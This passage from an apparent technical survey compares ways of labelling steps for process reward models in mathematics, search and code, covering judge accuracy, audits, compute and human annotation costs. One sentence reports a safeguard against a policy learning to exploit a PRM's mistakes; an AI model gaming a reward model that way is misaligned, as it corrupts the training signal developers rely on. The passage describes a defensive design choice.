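If a model judges well enough to label training data, a developer could use it directly as the evaluator instead of training one. The table compares prompted models with trained PRMs, using figures from Zhang and colleagues.

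| Evaluator | Omni-MATH errors located | Omni-MATH sound solutions passed | Average F1, all four parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Prompted models* | | | |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 36.6% | 90.9% | 61.2 |
| GPT-4o | 45.2% | 65.6% | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 55.7% | 68.0% | 71.5 |
| o1-mini | 74.8% | 91.7% | 87.9 |
| *Trained PRMs* | | | |
| PRM800K, 7B | 29.8% | 86.3% | 56.5 |
| Released Qwen PRM, 7B | 55.2% | 83.0% | 73.5 |
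| Released Qwen PRM, 72B | 64.8% | 78.8% | 78.3 |

All four prompted models beat the PRM trained on human labels, though most are much larger. The two reasoning models, QwQ and o1-mini, did best, and o1-mini scored almost ten points higher than the largest trained PRM. It located more errors than that PRM and raised fewer false alarms. OpenAI hasn't published o1-mini's training data, which may include human step labels, so its success is not evidence that such labels are unnecessary.

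The trained PRMs of 2026 described so far scored between about 48 and 66, which did not close this gap. These projects aimed for cheaper labels on small models, not for the highest possible score.

Strong prompted models are also better at some kinds of checking than others. GPT-5 graded whole proofs about as consistently as people did, but in the physics study described earlier, newer models usually failed to identify the wrong step. Step labelling requires that ability, so a model may grade solutions reliably but still produce poor step labels.

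### How judge labels fail

PRMs trained on a lenient judge's labels are lenient too. The PRM trained on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's labels for all 860,000 solutions accepted 95–99% of the error-free solutions in each part of ProcessBench, but it located only 44% of the errors in solutions to grade-school problems and 22% of those in Omni-MATH. Each error a judge misses becomes a label marking a wrong step as correct, and judges miss more errors on harder problems. The PRM was more lenient than the judge itself, which located 37% of the Omni-MATH errors when prompted directly.

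Other judges make the opposite mistake and reject sound solutions. QwQ-32B-Preview rejected 45% of those from OlympiadBench, and a PRM trained on its unfiltered labels could easily learn to do the same. Because judges can err in either direction, a developer has to test each one.

Errors that the models share are harder to detect. In the Qwen project, models from one family wrote the solutions, the continuations and the judge's verdicts. If they all misjudge the same false step, the continuations may succeed and the judge may mark the step correct, in which case consensus filtering will keep the bad label. Checking labels with a model from another developer lowers this risk, but only human review or a formal proof checker can measure how often both models are wrong together.

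### Audits outside mathematics

Two projects from 2026 used judge labels in areas where a step is harder to define than in mathematics. In *PRO-Step*, Kim, Lee and Kim (2026) trained a PRM for models that answer questions by searching Wikipedia. QwQ-32B labelled about 110,000 steps, most of them searches. The researchers kept the steps after an error, because a model can recover from a bad search by trying a better one. They instructed the judge to call a step bad unless it made a verifiable contribution, which is one way to counter leniency.

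The researchers then labelled 50 of the search records by the same rules and agreed with QwQ on 84% of steps. QwQ had labelled 64% of all steps good. If the researchers used the two labels in the same proportions, chance agreement would be 54% and kappa about 0.65.

In a second audit, Claude Opus 4.7 labelled 500 samples by the same rules, and its agreement with QwQ varied greatly with the type of step:

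| Type of step | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Final answers | 0.82 |
| Searches | 0.52 |
| Reasoning | 0.12 |
| All steps | 0.61 |

A kappa of 0.12 is barely better than chance. Kim and colleagues attribute it to the fact that judging whether a passage of reasoning is useful is subjective, and point out that such steps made up only 10% of the audit. They conclude that QwQ is a trustworthy labeller. That seems fair for final answers, but those were the easiest steps to label because QwQ was given the correct answer. Agreement was lowest on reasoning, which is what a PRM for mathematics has to judge. The overall figure of 0.61 would have been much lower for a task made up mostly of reasoning.

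The labels were still useful. Training with the PRM's scores raised the average share of exactly correct answers across five benchmarks from 32.7% to 34.5%. There was no version with human step labels for comparison.

*Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (Gan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies consensus filtering to software testing. Its models read a faulty program and write a test that exposes the bug, which requires both a suitable input and the correct expected output. The researchers could therefore check each finished test by running it instead of comparing it with a reference answer. They sampled eight continuations from each step and labelled the step good if the chance of success was at least 90% of what it had been before the step. DeepSeek-V3.2 then judged the same steps.

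The filter was stricter than Qwen's because it kept a solution only if the two methods agreed on every step. The completer was a Qwen coding model and the judge came from a different developer, which should make shared errors less likely.

Using the resulting PRM in reinforcement learning raised the share of successful tests on one benchmark from 25.2% to 27.7%, or 11 more successes in 437 tasks. This is modest evidence that the labels were good. Gan and colleagues gave the PRM's reward only to tests that had already succeeded when run, because a model might learn to exploit the PRM's mistakes on unfamiliar failures. The PRM's reward could therefore separate good steps from bad ones only in successful attempts.

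### Where human labels still come in

Some methods that need no human labels for training still benefit from them. SCAN's training data contains no human step labels, but Ding and colleagues developed its rules by comparing rollouts with the expert labels in ProcessBench. They then tested the finished PRM on the same ProcessBench solutions, so SCAN's small lead over PRM800K might shrink on a fresh benchmark.

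Gadetsky and colleagues also used no human step labels, but they trained on solutions from PRM800K. OpenAI had picked many of those solutions with the help of a PRM trained on human labels, so a developer starting from randomly sampled solutions might need more of them to get the same result.

Human labels can also complement machine-made ones, as they did for the running-estimate design in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*. The score fell from 65.8 to 61.8 when the researchers kept both kinds of label but stopped the final-answer labels from affecting what the model learned about earlier steps. The human labels were therefore most useful when the model could combine them with what it learned from a much larger set of final answers.

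## What does a label cost from each source?

Having a person read a difficult solution costs from a few dollars to tens of dollars, while a machine label for a whole solution often costs a cent or less in computing. Human labels remain more expensive after accounting for discarded items and wrong labels. Reference answers can reduce the difference much more, because rollouts need them and somebody may have to pay for them.

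### Human time and pay

McAleese and colleagues' reviewers took a median of about 50 minutes to write one code critique. Grading and review for Hard2Verify took about 2.5 hours per solution, or 16 minutes per step. Simpler work goes much faster. For *HaPRL* (2026), which trains a model to search images, one annotator answered each question and marked the evidence in about 1.5 minutes.

Few projects publish what they paid. *SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark for AI tutors, paid doctoral students $15 an hour, crowd workers $10 and undergraduates $5. At $15 an hour, a code critique would cost $12.50, and labelling a Hard2Verify solution would cost about $38, or about $4 per step. These estimates are low because experienced programmers and mathematicians often earn several times that rate.

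### Counting the continuations

Take a ten-step solution with 50 tokens per step. A program that samples eight continuations after each of the first nine steps needs 72 of them. (The usual count of 80 includes the last step, after which there is nothing left to write.) A continuation from step 1 has nine steps to write and one from step 9 has only one, so the total is

8 × 50 × (9 + 8 + … + 1) = 18,000 tokens.

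Binary search, which keeps halving the part of the solution that could contain the first error, needs at most four checks here, or 32 continuations. Ding and colleagues instead check the steps in order and stop at the first one from which every continuation fails. The cheaper method depends on where the error is:

| Method | First error at step 2 | First error at step 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Check all nine steps | 72 continuations, 18,000 tokens | 72 continuations, 18,000 tokens |
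| Check in order, stop at the first failure | 16 continuations, 6,800 tokens | 72 continuations, 18,000 tokens |
| Binary search | 32 continuations, 11,600 tokens | 24 continuations, 3,200 tokens |

In ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues found that a large share of first errors occurred within the first few steps, even on Olympiad-level problems. Binary search therefore saves less in practice than the number of checks suggests.

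Luo and colleagues report that OmegaPRM produced 15 million data points with the same computation that yielded 200,000 when every step was checked, a 75-fold gain. Binary search alone would roughly halve the number of continuations, so most of the gain must come from reusing continuations as new solutions to search. Many of the resulting data points share their opening steps, so they are less varied than the same number of separate solutions. The team also trained on only 1.5 million of them, 7.5 times the number produced by checking every step.

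Ding and colleagues found this kind of tree search inefficient for large datasets. Each search depends on the result of the one before, so running many at once is hard, and storing the trees takes a lot of memory. They estimate that SCAN, which uses plain rollouts on fewer solutions, needs 6% of the compute of ordinary rollout labelling.

### Comparing rollouts with a judge

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, measured the quantities needed for this comparison on about a million solutions by Qwen models. The average solution had 8.8 steps and 625 tokens, and the reasoning model QwQ-32B wrote 1,920 tokens when checking one. Since a continuation is on average about half as long as a full solution, rollout labels take

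8.8 × 8 × 625 / 2 ≈ 22,000 tokens,

or more than eleven times as many as one pass by the judge. But a judge is usually a larger model, and the computation for each token grows roughly in proportion to a model's size. The table allows for this by multiplying tokens by parameters and setting one pass by a 32-billion-parameter judge to 1.

| Labelling method | Tokens written per solution | Relative computation |
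|---|---|---|
| Rollouts at every step, 7B completer | 22,100 | 2.5 |
| Rollouts with binary search, 7B completer | 10,000 | 1.1 |
| Rollouts at every step, 1.5B completer | 22,100 | 0.5 |
| One judge pass, 32B | 1,920 | 1 |
| Four judge passes, 32B | 7,700 | 4 |
| Sixteen judge passes, 32B | 30,700 | 16 |

A single judge pass and a set of rollouts cost about the same, to within a factor of three. Voting over 16 judge passes costs far more than either.

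### From tokens to money

SCAN's 197,000 examples took 374.5 GPU hours to produce, including writing the solutions. *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost* (2025) gives a rental price of $2.79 an hour for an H100, a fast data-centre chip, in January 2025. At that price, the dataset would have cost about $1,050, or half a cent per example.

For judge labels, Ding and colleagues timed a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on four A100 GPUs. It checked one solution every two seconds, or 450 per GPU hour. *Utility-Focused LLM Annotation for Retrieval and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) assumes an A100 costs $0.80 an hour. At that price, checking a solution costs about 0.2 cents. A 32-billion-parameter judge would cost four to five times as much, or about 0.8 cents.

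These calculations ignore the cost of reading the prompt, which can matter when prompts are long. In *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter labelling model on one H100 answered about 627 short requests a minute, but only 61 to 109 when each prompt had 7,000 tokens. The longer requests cost 0.04 to 0.08 cents each at the January 2025 price.

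Commercial models can be cheap too. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (April 2026), GPT-5.2 labelled 25,974 TikTok comments for $28, or about 0.1 cents each. The researchers put the cost of human labels at about ten times that. Checking a mathematics solution takes more reading and writing than classifying a comment, so a commercial model would cost more per solution. All these prices were at least seven months old in December 2026, but they would have to rise a hundredfold before machine labels cost nearly as much as expert ones.

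### Inserted errors

Inserting an error takes work both to write it and to check that it is an error. In *SWE-at-Scale* (2026), which creates bugs in software projects to train coding agents, having a model modify working code took 4,500 to 10,200 tokens per bug, and having it rewrite the code took 35,000 to 63,000. The paper's own method, which builds on past bug fixes, took about 17,500.

Many attempts fail the check. *SWE-smith* (2025) reports that 17,887 of 31,950 modifications (56%) produced a usable bug, compared with 35% of rewrites. A developer therefore needs, on average, about 1.8 modifications or 2.9 rewrites for each usable bug. The yield tended to be lower in projects whose tests covered less of the code, so producing bugs cheaply depends partly on existing tests.

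In mathematics, checking an inserted error can take more tokens than inserting it. A model could rewrite a whole ten-step solution to include an error in about 500 tokens, but a judge like QwQ-32B would write almost four times as many to confirm the error. Inserting errors by hand, as was done for CriticGPT, costs far more.

### Cost per usable label

A simple formula allows for discarded items and wrong labels:

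cost per correct label = cost per item / (share kept × share of kept labels that are correct).

Discarded solutions make human labels more expensive. The solutions kept in ProcessBench needed an average of 3.5 expert readings each. The researchers discarded 30% of all solutions, mostly after five readings without agreement. Including those readings, each usable solution took about 5.6. If a reading took ten minutes at $15 an hour, a usable label would cost about $14, compared with $2.50 for a single reading.

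PRM800K lost less this way. Lightman and colleagues collected 1,085,590 step labels and kept about 800,000, after removing quality-control items and steps that labellers could not complete. If each step took one minute at $15 an hour, labelling would have taken about 18,000 hours and cost about $270,000, or 34 cents per usable label. The one-minute figure is an assumption, but the estimate suggests why the team could run the full process only once.

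Consensus filtering, which keeps a solution only if rollouts and a judge agree, also discards many solutions; the Qwen team kept 40–50%. Labelling a solution both ways takes about 24,000 tokens by Duan and colleagues' counts, so at that rate each usable solution takes 48,000 to 60,000 tokens. A single pass by QwQ-32B takes 1,920 tokens and discards no solutions.

Adding rollouts to a strong judge may not produce a better PRM, despite the extra tokens. Duan and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 100,000 solutions labelled by QwQ-32B alone and reached a first-error F1 of 67.3. Ding and colleagues used the same judge plus rollouts to label 100,000 examples, and reached 52.5 with ordinary rollouts and 60.8 with SCAN's cleaned ones. Duan's problems were much more varied, so the comparison does not show that the rollouts did harm, but it gives developers reason to try the judge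 alone before adding rollouts.

Wrong labels raise the cost of each correct one. Ding and colleagues found that ordinary rollouts mislabelled 52–56% of ProcessBench solutions, and that SCAN's cleaning reduced this to 19–29%. A correct label therefore costs a little over twice as much as a raw label before cleaning, and 1.2 to 1.4 times as much after it.

The formula still understates the value of accuracy, because it counts a wrong label only as wasted money, when that label can also train the PRM to make mistakes. ScalePRM's judge was right on 76% of steps with one check and 89% with a vote of 16. Voting raised the trained model's F1 by about four to six points, even though the formula gives 18 checks per correct label with voting and 1.3 without it.

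### Costs that are easy to miss

Rollouts require reference answers, which are free when they come with an existing collection such as MATH but can otherwise cost far more than the computing. *Utility-Focused LLM Annotation for Retrieval and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* describes a method of labelling useful passages for search engines that took $448 of GPU time but also needed a human-written answer to each of 491,007 queries. At nine cents each, the answers brought the total to $44,639.

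An expert answer to a new competition problem would cost much more than nine cents, although one answer can be reused for many solutions. SCAN's 197,000 examples came from 7,500 problems. At $10 each, the answers would have added 38 cents to the cost of every example, more than 70 times the cost of the computing. Saving money on answers can also harm training. When Ding and colleagues added some synthetic problems, the PRM got significantly worse, and they suspected that many of the problems were unsolvable or had wrong reference answers.

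A model can't generate some continuations on its own. Continuing a conversation realistically, for example, may require a reply from a real user. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) therefore uses a judge to label the conversation so far, although this makes the labels noisier.

Training human annotators can cost more than the labelling itself. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) reports that new annotators typically needed 1.5 to 3 months of paid training to reach 90% accuracy, and that this training was the project's largest single cost. Reviewing the labels adds to the cost. For *OSReward* (2026), three people judged each record of an AI agent using a computer, and experienced researchers settled disagreements. The judging and review took roughly 800 hours in all.

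### Labelling only the uncertain solutions

A developer can also save money by labelling fewer solutions. Duan and colleagues' method, ActPRM, gives one PRM several scoring heads that start from different random values. The PRM scores each unlabelled solution, and the judge labels it only if the heads disagree or their average confidence is below 95% at any step up to the first suspected error. Scoring takes little compute because the PRM reads the solution without generating any text.

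On a pool of 100,000 solutions, ActPRM used half the labels and matched the F1 of 67.3 achieved by full labelling. It scored 3.3 points higher than a PRM trained on the same number of randomly chosen labels. The researchers picked the confidence thresholds by their results on ProcessBench, which probably inflates ActPRM's score a little, but most of the other settings they tested also beat random selection.

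They then applied the same thresholds to 1.06 million solutions and had QwQ-32B label 563,030 of them. The resulting PRM reached 75.0, compared with 73.5 for the Qwen team's released PRM of the same size. Duan and colleagues estimate that their labels took 6% as many tokens as the Qwen team's. They assume the Qwen team labelled 860,000 solutions, but the team later filtered 3 million, so the true share could be lower. But the estimate leaves out the roughly 0.66 billion tokens used to write the million solutions, compared with 1.2 billion for labelling.

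ActPRM skips solutions that the PRM has misjudged with confidence. OpenAI targeted these cases by selecting convincing wrong-answer solutions, but its method needs reference answers, which ActPRM does not. The advantage of OpenAI's method may also shrink as more solutions are labelled. When Lightman and colleagues selected 200 of every 1,000 solutions, the PRM performed slightly below the trend from smaller selections, perhaps because selecting such a large share left less room to choose.

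Other projects save labels in different ways. *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* labels only failed attempts in one of its tasks, so the number of requests per training step fell from about 116 to 14 as the model improved. *VRPRM* (2025) trained a PRM for problems with images on 5,500 carefully checked step labels and another 40,000 examples for reinforcement learning. The resulting PRM beat one trained on 400,000 examples by seven points, although the two had different base models. But it took about four times as long per example when it wrote out its reasoning.

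### When a small human set is worth buying

At $2.50 for a ten-minute human reading and 0.8 cents for a judge label, one human label costs as much as about 300 machine labels. Human labels are therefore the better buy for training only if each is about 300 times as informative. They are not in competition mathematics, where SCAN's machine-labelled data matched the human-labelled PRM800K on ProcessBench with fewer than half as many examples.

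A small human-labelled set makes more sense for checking the machine labels. If a judge is right about 80% of the time, 100 human-labelled solutions measure its accuracy to within about eight percentage points, and 400 to within four. Reading each solution once, labelling 100 would take a person 17 hours and cost $250. A set of 100 is enough to detect a judge that misses most errors, and is worth buying before machine-labelling even a few tens of thousands of solutions.

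Reading 400 solutions three times each would take 200 hours and cost $3,000. ActPRM's 563,030 judge labels would cost about $4,500 at the prices above, so the larger check makes sense at around that scale, or when several projects can share it. In *HaPRL*, for example, the annotator spent 27.6 hours on 1,104 questions, and every training run in the study reused the results as a reference for its judge.

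Human labels are also worth buying for training when there are no reference answers and judges are unreliable, as with long proofs. The gains from training on the Open Proof Corpus suggest that a few thousand labels can be enough.
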